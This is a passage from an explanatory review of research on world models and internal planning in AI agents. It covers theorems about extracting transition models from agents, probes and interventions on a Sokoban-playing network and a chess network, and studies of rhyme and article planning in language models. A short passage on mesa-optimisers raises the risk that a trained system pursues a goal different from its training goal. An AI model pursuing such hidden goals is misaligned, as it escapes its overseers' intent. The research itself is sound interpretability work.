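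Theorem 2 is consistent with Brooks's view that a robot can manage without an internal model, but it applies only to agents that never pursue anything beyond the next state. Theorem 1 applies to agents that can be given long and varied goals. Many useful machines fall between the two. For example, a DreamerV3 actor trained on one Atari game plans for long-term reward but accepts no other goals, so neither theorem establishes what its policy must encode.

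### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. The table gives the average error of the extracted probabilities for some of the combinations they tested.

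| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

None of these agents met the theorem's conditions, because at every depth they failed completely at some goals. The extraction still worked fairly well, since their average performance was good. This matters because real agents are likely to fail completely at some goals too.

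However, the agents were already model-based. Each learned a transition model from its experience and used it to make its choices, although the extraction procedure had access only to the choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that researchers already know is there. It doesn't test the theorem's most striking implication, that an agent trained without a model acquires one.

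The errors that remained at great depth probably came from the agents' own models. There are 100 state-action pairs, so 10,000 random steps give about 100 tries of each. An estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the 0.031 in the table. Richens and colleagues make the related theoretical point that if an agent is competent by the standards of its own model rather than those of the real environment, the same procedure returns the agent's model, including its mistakes.

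The procedure does not scale to large environments in this form. Even one with 20 states has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and each requires several goals. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable versions to future work. They hope that extracted models will eventually help with safety schemes that need an accurate model of an agent's environment.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

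Many agents choose actions partly at random, and few observe everything that matters. A February 2026 paper by Cifuentes, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both cases.

For randomised agents, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between Rob's two alternatives would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and the researcher would learn nothing from its choices. If the failure rate is below one half, the agent must favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference is large enough, so the researcher looks for the value of k at which the agent starts to favour the other alternative. The guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent. With P = 0.5, a depth of 51 and a δ of 0.4, the largest possible error is about 0.28, compared with 0.13 under the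 original theorem.

Cifuentes also found a simpler set of goals that works for deterministic agents. The researcher offers the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of counting successes. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.2. The chance of seven failures in a row is 0.21, so a perfect agent prefers that to a single success. The chance of eight failures in a row is 0.17, so the agent prefers the single success. From this switch alone, the researcher can infer that the probability is between about 0.19 and 0.20. An agent therefore needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

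The result extends to hidden states, even when every state looks the same to the agent and it has no way to find out where it is. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. There is also no time limit, so after the opening move, an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts, and no cleverer route would improve its chances. As Cifuentes points out, the agent only needs to work out which alternative is likelier.

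The result fails if goals refer to observations instead. An agent in a world where everything looks the same could then be perfect without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false.

Nayebi (2026) did judge success by observations in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, a paper from the following month. The agent bets on whether it will observe an event after a given sequence of actions. Even perfect betting may not reveal the probabilities, because a 60% chance and a 90% chance both call for a bet on "yes". To recover them, the researcher has to make the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and repeat this with many different odds. Nayebi and Cifuentes give the agent different goals, so their different conclusions about whether hidden states prevent recovery don't conflict.

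Nayebi requires only good average performance on the tested tasks, which is more realistic than a guarantee for every goal. The paper also includes a theorem about memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, both with high confidence. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories will bet badly after at least one of them. An agent that performs well must therefore remember whatever in its past affects the predictions on which it is tested, but it doesn't have to store any predictions.

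### The good regulator theorem

The idea that success requires a model is much older. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator, such as an airport control tower, that responds to a system to keep it under control. The system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible, meaning that their entropy is as low as possible.

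Conant and Ashby prove this by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal regulator responds to the same state of the system in two ways, with different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one response to the other would then make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and using only one of them would work just as well. The simplest optimal regulator thus has a fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this matching of responses to states a model.

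A list of fixed responses is a policy, though, and it need not predict anything. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above it contains no information about how quickly a room warms up. In some systems the best response is the same in every state, and then the "model" contains no information about the system at all. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover every optimal regulator, because some are needlessly complicated and have no fixed responses. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that theirs might be "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper.

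Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) respond in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* by treating the model as an interpretation that an observer can apply to any agent that regulates successfully. This preserves the general idea that good regulators have models, but a model in an observer's description is weaker than one the agent has had to learn.

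Theorem 1 proves more than Conant and Ashby's result because it concerns transition probabilities, which an agent would need for prediction, and limits how far they can differ from those of the real environment. It also assumes more, because the agent that Richens and colleagues describe must be competent at a huge number of tasks, while Conant and Ashby's regulator has only one.

### Does the extraction procedure do the work?

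When a probe finds information in a network, the result may come partly from the probe's own training. The extraction procedure avoids this problem because no part of it is trained. The researcher supplies a list of states and actions, the wording of the goals and the arithmetic that turns a switch into an estimate, but none of these contains the value of P. If Rob always moved clockwise first, the procedure would return the same estimate for slippery and dry floors, because the estimate can track the floor only through his choices.

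The goals are a better target for criticism. Setting one comes close to asking the agent directly for the probability, and Cifuentes's observation about random wandering shows how little else the goals require. An agent that can reliably say whether seven successes in ten is too many to expect obviously has some information about the success rate. The theorem's importance depends on whether general competence includes the ability to achieve goals of this kind. Theorem 1 would not apply to a household robot that was excellent at cooking and cleaning but hopeless when told to make a jar lid stick on more than six of its next ten attempts.

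Richens and colleagues have a partial answer. Their proof uses only a small set of goals for each transition, and they think it likely that many other sets would work, including tasks that aren't goals of this form. Cifuentes's result, which uses simpler goals, is some evidence for this. But neither paper derives its result from tasks people ordinarily give agents. More generally, Nayebi notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

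### From encoded dynamics to represented futures

The conference proceedings list the work as *General agents need world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and Abel, but "contain" is a safer verb than "need". Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a world model, but don't prove that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

Two robots with exactly the same policy could still choose their actions in different ways. Suppose the first runs rollouts before every move, as MuZero does, and picks the best, while the second looks up the right action for each history and goal in an enormous table compiled in advance. The extraction procedure would return the same transition probabilities for both, since it depends only on their choices. Both robots therefore have a world model, although a researcher would need to give the second a long series of goals to extract predictions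 from its table. But only the first robot represents future states when it acts.

The same argument applies to planned futures. The first robot might store its chosen route for the next ten moves or recompute it before each move. If the policy were the same either way, the extraction procedure could not detect the difference. No theorem that starts from the policy alone can settle such questions, so researchers need probes and interventions.

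## A Sokoban-playing network that forms plans without being built to

Researchers have used both probes and interventions on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Its designers gave it no simulator and no search procedure, and it learned only from rewards. Yet it works out routes many moves ahead, stores them in its internal activity and replaces them when they fail. The theorem about general agents doesn't cover it, because it has only ever had one kind of goal.

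### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Pushing a box onto a target can also be a mistake if it blocks the only way to another box. A good player has to notice such problems before pushing. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area, and a program generates so many of them that memorising solutions doesn't help.

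*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board. The standard version has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square. Each of these 32 numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a map of the board called a channel. The network updates each square's numbers mainly from the previous numbers for that square and its neighbours. It runs the whole update three times before each move, in steps called ticks, and carries the numbers over to the next move.

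No part of this design simulates actions or compares alternatives, but its board-shaped memory suits a game on a grid. The DRC solved 99% of test levels, while a recurrent network without such a memory solved 74%. I2A, an agent with a built-in simulator, solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar levels, learn from limited data and benefit from extra thinking time, and the DRC did all three. Its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes instead of four. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also produce this behaviour.

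### Reading the plan from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC of their own and guessed that it would represent two facts about every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square; and
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Both facts concern the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could label the squares only after each episode ended.

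Bush and colleagues' smallest probe took as input only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. For comparison, they trained probes on what the board showed at that square, and they repeated both tests with 3 × 3 patches. They scored the probes by macro F1, which gives the five values equal weight, so a probe can't score well just by always answering "never", the correct value for most squares. The table shows the average of the scores they report for the five values, in whichever layer did best.

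| Fact | Input to the probe | Network's activity | Board alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 3 × 3 patch | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 3 × 3 patch | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The comparison with the baseline favours the network in one respect, because a powerful enough probe could solve the puzzle from the complete board and predict much of the agent's behaviour without the network. But a probe with 160 parameters that reads only one square can't solve Sokoban, so the network must have already done most of the computation and stored the result at that square.

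### How plans form over time

When the probes' outputs are drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly join into paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which can save a lot of computation. If each step offers three options and the solution is ten steps long, a search from one end may have to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two five-step searches consider 2 × 3⁵ = 486. MuZero searches only forwards. The DRC also extends several paths at once, because it updates all the squares together.

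The network sometimes forms a bad plan early on and then revises it. In one level, it first represented the shortest route for a box, which ran down a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have got behind it for the next push or reached another box beyond it. Within a few ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one. In other levels, it initially planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

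Bush and colleagues chose these examples from levels they had designed by hand, so the examples don't show how often such corrections happen. They tested thinking time more systematically, by making the agent stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, over 1,000 episodes. During the pause, the plans that the probes extracted became better predictions of what the agent later did.

Another test used a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and a second target in its entrance. The agent started next to another box that it could push straight onto the nearer target, but this would seal the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra thinking steps. It needed two extra steps to do so when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. A search that works backwards from the far end would be expected to show this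 pattern. The result isn't conclusive, because information travels mostly between neighbouring squares in this network, so any rule that depended on the far end might also take longer in a longer corridor.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that another DRC agent often paces before it commits to a push, and that its plan changes faster while it does so. The pacing may give the network more time to plan. A smaller version with one layer and one tick also benefited from thinking time, but it seemed limited to short-term plans.

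### Making the agent follow a different plan

To test whether the plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The researchers then edited the numbers that the network stored for particular squares:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the square's 32 numbers in one layer, and w is the 32 weights the probe learned for one value, such as "never" or "left". The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added weights of similar size from untrained probes.

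| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Control | Route of a box | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

There were 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Results for the controls varied widely, so some random edits must have worked quite well. Blocking the short route also contributed to the success rate, which fell without it, especially for the agent's own route.

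A further experiment is more persuasive because the edit didn't specify the action that had to change. It used 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without thinking time. The researchers edited the network's activity at the corridor's entrance to represent the agent stepping through that square later, but didn't edit the plan for the nearby box. When they did this in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way instead of onto the target. The network had adjusted its next push to fit a later part of the plan, which a simple link between each square's activity and the next move wouldn't explain.

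### How the network extends a path and abandons it

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a DRC trained for two billion steps, eight times as long as Bush and colleagues' agent, and found that they could read its plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 20 represent pushes of a box in a particular direction, 10 represent the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 channels "path channels". A high value at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

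Editing the box channels made the agent take a different action in 86% of attempts, compared with 83% using probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53% and 21%. The researchers concluded that the probes had also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

The weights between these channels show how a path grows. Suppose the plan is to push a box right from the third square in a row. The push will put the box on the fourth square, so one set of weights, a plan extension kernel, raises the "push right" value there too. Another kernel extends the plan backwards, from the fourth square to the third. The network has learned part of Sokoban's transition function, that a push moves a box by one square, although nobody trained it to predict anything about the board. The kernels that turn a path are weaker, so a path runs straight until something stops it. Where short-term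 plans for different directions compete at one square, the strongest suppresses the others.

The same parts can undo a path. Taufeeque and colleagues traced an example on an enlarged board:

1. The network extends a path backwards from a target until it reaches a junction. The kernel for going straight is stronger than the one for turning, so the path goes straight on and suppresses the turn.
2. The path meets a wall, turns a corner and continues until it meets another wall.
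3. This second wall produces a strong negative value at the end of the path.
4. The kernels carry the negative value back along the path, which weakens it all the way to the junction.
5. With its rival weakened, the turn at the junction becomes active. A new path grows from there and joins the one coming forwards from the box.

When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan had collapsed next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the collapse in 85% of cases in channels for the more distant future, and in 49% of cases in channels for the next few moves, where negative values also have other functions.

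The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more DRCs they had trained separately, so this way of planning is not unique to one training run. It may still be specific to the DRC's design or to Sokoban.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, and suggests a move after a single pass through its layers. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe could extract the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

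Jenner and colleagues also used activation patching, and found that changing the activity on squares that would matter later in the line had an unusually large effect on the network's current move. Some parts of the network carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, much as the DRC's backward kernels do. The evidence comes from tactical puzzles that are hard to judge without looking ahead, so it doesn't show that the network looks ahead in every position.

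Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead, and evidence that it considers more than one line. How far it looked ahead depended heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where the network has the correct solution but then loses it. It concluded that look-ahead works normally in these puzzles but is overridden by learned preferences. A network can therefore represent a good line of play and still choose a different move.

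### Is this planning?

Strictly defined, planning means using an explicit model to work out the consequences of possible actions, and the DRC has no separate component that does this. Bush and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires an agent to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by these sequences when it acts. The probes are good evidence that the DRC forms such sequences, and the interventions show that the sequences influence its actions, but it is harder to establish whether the DRC evaluates them.

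Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels don't reflect the length of a route, even though each extra step reduces the agent's reward. In one test, they gave the network two unfinished paths, each two squares short of the target. When completed, one would be 13 squares long and the other 7, and the network chose the longer one. It normally picks short routes only because it finishes them first.

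Planning programs also consist of simple rules. Breadth-first search, a standard planning algorithm, likewise finds the shortest route by reaching the goal along it first, without comparing the lengths of finished routes. The DRC's rules count as planning because together they build a route, test it against obstacles and replace it if it fails, and the experiment with the wall shows how they do this.

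However, the network's planning is narrow and sometimes erratic. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can change the plan for no good reason. On boards much larger than those used in training, planned paths fade before they reach the other end, although strengthening the weights that maintain them by 20% to 40% helped. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets in levels with no agent, which suggests that it applies the same procedure whether or not an agent can carry out the plan.

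Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own optimisation process. Such systems are a concern because this goal may differ from the one used in training. The only difference they report in this network is the harmless one about route length.

### How the stored plan lasts and changes

Unlike MuZero's search tree, the DRC's plan carries over from one move to the next. To test whether the network depends on this, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had kept from the previous step, but let the network recompute what it could from a single observation. The share of levels solved fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by about 11%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41%. The network was therefore relying on the stored plan and couldn't work it out afresh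 at every step.

Some path channels represent roughly the next ten moves, and others represent moves from about 10 to 50 steps away. This division is useful when two boxes have to cross the same square. Suppose the agent must push one box right from that square now and another down from it later. The short-term channel for "right" suppresses the short-term channel for "down", but a long-term channel stores the later push without affecting the current one. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the later push moves into the short-term channel for "down".

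This is a simple form of delayed intention, since the network stores an action until an event makes it timely. But it is closer to working memory than to prospective memory, because the delay lasts only a few dozen moves within a single task and the board that prompted the plan stays in view throughout.

The network also revises its plan when the level changes. Bush and colleagues added walls that blocked planned routes, and the network found another route in all five of the examples they present. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in three of five examples. They suggest that it may stop searching once it has found a complete route. If so, it would replan more readily when its route is blocked than when a shorter one opens.

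The plan doesn't record when each push will happen. A push's presence in a path channel marks it as future, and once the agent makes the push, the new positions on the board cause the network to delete the entry. The channel alone doesn't show whether an entry is a prediction or an intention. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on what the agent went on to do, so the probes could have scored just as well if the network were only forecasting the agent's behaviour. The interventions justify calling these routes planned futures, because editing the routes changes where the agent goes.

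## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

The Sokoban network stores its plans on an internal map of the board, but a language model has no board. It is trained mostly to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it, so it might improvise verse and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. A rhyming couplet is a good test of this because the second line has to make sense and also end on a sound set by the first. A writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits.

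The models in these experiments are transformers. For each token, a transformer computes one internal state per layer. Its attention heads move information between tokens, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers can therefore investigate at which token and in which layer information about a future word first appears, and whether the model uses it there.

### The carrot and the rabbit

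In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected to find that Haiku improvised its rhymes. To trace how it arrived at "rabbit", they used a second network that imitates part of Haiku's computation with 30 million units called features. These features are mostly inactive, and often respond to one recognisable concept, such as a word or a rhyme. The imitation is imperfect, so it gives only hypotheses about which features led to a word. The researchers tested these hypotheses by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku itself.

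Features for the rhyming sound were active at the word "it". At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, those features activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later helped produce the final word. They also helped produce "like", by activating features that usually precede comparisons.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer makes a comparison. They also suppressed the features for both candidate words and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This made "green" a likely ending when they made the change at the line break, but the same change had no effect at other tokens.

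Researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems and found that Haiku ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, it wrote a sensible second line, "Upon the meadow's verdant green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light".

These results show that Haiku can plan a line, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some plans or Haiku sometimes wrote without one. They chose their published examples from cases where the method worked, and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

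### What would count as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the result into a definition. A language model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, and not merely as the next token.
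2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce words that prepare for it.

The "rabbit" features meet both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen contrast them with a hypothetical case that meets only the first. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" either way, so the representation doesn't affect the word before "Austin".

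Many earlier studies met neither condition. They trained a probe to predict a future word from a model's activity and treated success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen's counterexample is a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the model's activity at 4, a probe could probably predict that 10 will come three numbers later. But the model only needs to add 2 to the latest number, so it need not represent 10 until it reaches 8.

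The example also shows why an intervention isn't always enough. If a researcher changes the model's internal 4 to 14, the model will write 16, 18 and 20, so the early change alters later numbers. But each number follows from the one before. The model didn't write 16 in order to reach 20, whereas Haiku wrote "like a starving" partly because "rabbit" was coming. The second condition separates these cases, and several of the disagreements below depend on whether a study tested it.

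### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

The simplest plans that meet both conditions are very short. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the profession. If it is going to write "accountant", it needs "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". In a second task, some animals leave a group, and the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it writes how many remain, as in "there is 1" or "there are 3". Hanna and Ameisen ran these tests on Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba that come in several sizes but are otherwise similar.

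| Parameters | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Fails |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Slightly below chance |
| 8 billion | More often | Always |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Always |

The small models could do the subtraction. They wrote things like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb, so they couldn't use the number to choose a word that came before it.

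In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made models less likely to write "an" in examples they had got right. In examples they had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Models of these two sizes seem to have the beginnings of the mechanism but activate too few of the relevant features. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write by default and can get right without a plan.

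The "accountant" features promote "an" mostly through intermediate features for choosing an article, rather than directly because the two words so often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the "accountant" features while holding all the others fixed, so that only direct effects remained, and most of the benefit disappeared. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is harder to rule out for articles, but it's unlikely to explain "is 1 dog left".

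### Why most of Qwen-3's couplets do not qualify

Planning a whole line is harder. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model mostly didn't plan the second line, but it still completed about 60% of the couplets with a perfect rhyme, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The model showed little sign of having planned an ending when it began the second line. Towards the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line. The model then copied the rhyming sound from there and used it to choose the last word.

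To test both conditions, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyming sound at the end of the first line and activated those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is moderate evidence of forward planning. The line's wording also changed. To test whether the new wording prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word and asked the models to supply it, with the intervention still in place. The models were no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the new wording than after the original, as one would expect if the intervention had disturbed the line without making the model write towards a new ending.

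In a small minority of couplets, however, the larger models planned a phrase, though not a whole line, by activating a feature for a particular word slightly early, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in the middle of simple stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word in, and larger models did so more often.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning develops late because it is hard to learn and ordinary training does little to encourage it. During training, a model predicts each token of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still continues from the correct "an" in the text, so it never has to finish a sentence that contains its own mistake.

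### Information at the line break that models do not use

Haiku may store its planned rhyme at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for similar plans in 14 models from the open Qwen-3, Gemma-3 (Google) and Llama-3 (Meta) families. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's activity at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote that word.

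In the largest model of each family, the probe was clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the new line. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, and these did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The rhyme information was therefore specific to couplets, and the larger models all seemed to be storing a plan.

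Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui made pairs of prompts that differed in one rhyming word, such as "fright" and "fear". They then patched the activity at a single token from one prompt into the other to see whether the rhyme would switch. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activity in all layers at once.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyming word | Replaced at the line break |
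|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 12 billion parameters | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 used the information at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced its activity at the line break in one layer at a time, the effect peaked at 63%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because they used five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. They also tested many more prompts with a steering vector, which shifts activity from the average for one rhyme towards the average for another. Applying it at the line break redirected 85% to 95% of rhymes. The other large models remained close to zero.

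In Gemma-3, replacing the activity at the rhyming word changed the model's rhyme in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where the activity at the line break began to determine the rhyme instead. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect. When they replaced all five in a test that isolated what the heads had copied from the rhyming word, 57% of rhymes were redirected, about 90% of the peak of 63%. Replacing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

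In Qwen-3 and Llama-3, attention may carry the sound to the line break just because the rhyming word is nearby and prominent, even if the model never uses the sound from that position later.

### Is steering the first line's last word enough?

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) concluded more broadly that latent planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as a billion parameters. They tested 23 open models using steering vectors. To steer a model from rhymes like "sick" to rhymes like "pain", they averaged its activity over first lines ending in each sound, subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average, and added one and a half times the difference at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in the models that were worst at rhyming.

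This result is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the word "sick" has a sound whether or not the model plans to rhyme with it. Changing the model's representation of that sound is much like editing the prompt, as in changing 4 to 14 in the counting sequence. The model will write a different ending, but it may look up the first line's rhyme only when it needs the rhyming word, as Qwen-3 appeared to do. Steering at the line break is more informative, because the line break has no sound. Steering there had a strong effect only in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, an older model that Ma and Rui did not test.

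The evidence that bears on planning comes from the words between the two rhyming words. One model followed a first line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to complete what was left. If the model had chosen the earlier words to lead to "trick", they should make that word more likely even without the first line. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered towards a different rhyme favoured that rhyme to a similar degree.

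Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen-3, one of the families that Maar and colleagues also tested, but their test was less sensitive. Maar and colleagues removed every clue to the rhyme except the wording that led up to it, so even a slight bias in that wording could show up. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept the new rhyme active, so the model already had strong information about how to end the line, and the wording could add little. A short phrase that fits the rhyme would be enough to pass Maar and colleagues' test. Both results are therefore compatible with models that prepare for a rhyme a word or two in advance and rarely any earlier.

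The two groups' results on articles differ for similar reasons. Maar and colleagues asked questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale", and steered the model towards one of them at the question mark. This shifted the balance between "a" and "an" in all 23 models, whereas the smallest Qwen-3 models never chose "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's task. But shifting the balance is easier than making a model choose correctly, and the prompts included two worked examples, one with each article. Steering may also have added information about the article as well as the animal. Unlike Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues did not separate direct from indirect effects.

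### The same couplet without a plan

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. To count as part of a plan, a feature must point to a specific future word. Suppressing the feature early must also change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the future word, and prevent the future word from appearing. The test excludes cases where the future word was already in the prompt or where suppression produced nonsense.

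A version of Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme is as good as Haiku's, but no feature passed the test. Some features responded to the sound of "it", and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". These combined to favour "habit" only when the model reached the final word. A couplet can therefore rhyme and make sense without any plan, so the quality of the verse is weak evidence of how a model wrote it.

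The same model planned in some programming tasks. In one, it calculated tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, using the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. While it was writing the first bracket, a feature for the "2" in the formula was already active, and suppressing this feature made the model switch from the formula to a method that gave wrong answers. Whether the feature represents the digit or the whole formula, it stands for something the model had yet to write. Elsewhere the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

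This test probably misses some plans. A model might choose a line's final sound before its final word, and a feature for the sound might not point to the word clearly enough for the test to detect the plan. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 is also much smaller than the models in which steering at the line break worked. Its failure to plan the couplet doesn't contradict the results for Haiku or the larger Gemma models.

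### How much the task matters

Writing a couplet benefits from a certain amount of planning, and other tasks may benefit from more or less. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks. They took each model's activity as it read the prompt and compressed it into a short code, did the same for its activity just before each output token, and measured how much information the two codes shared.

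One task was to continue sentences in an invented grammar in which most rules concern neighbouring words. The code for the prompt contained a good deal of information about the next token, but only about a fifth as much about the token ten places later. Another task was to find a route through a network of numbered points, given a jumbled list of the connections between them. In this task, the information about later points stayed high. On short routes, the code for the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

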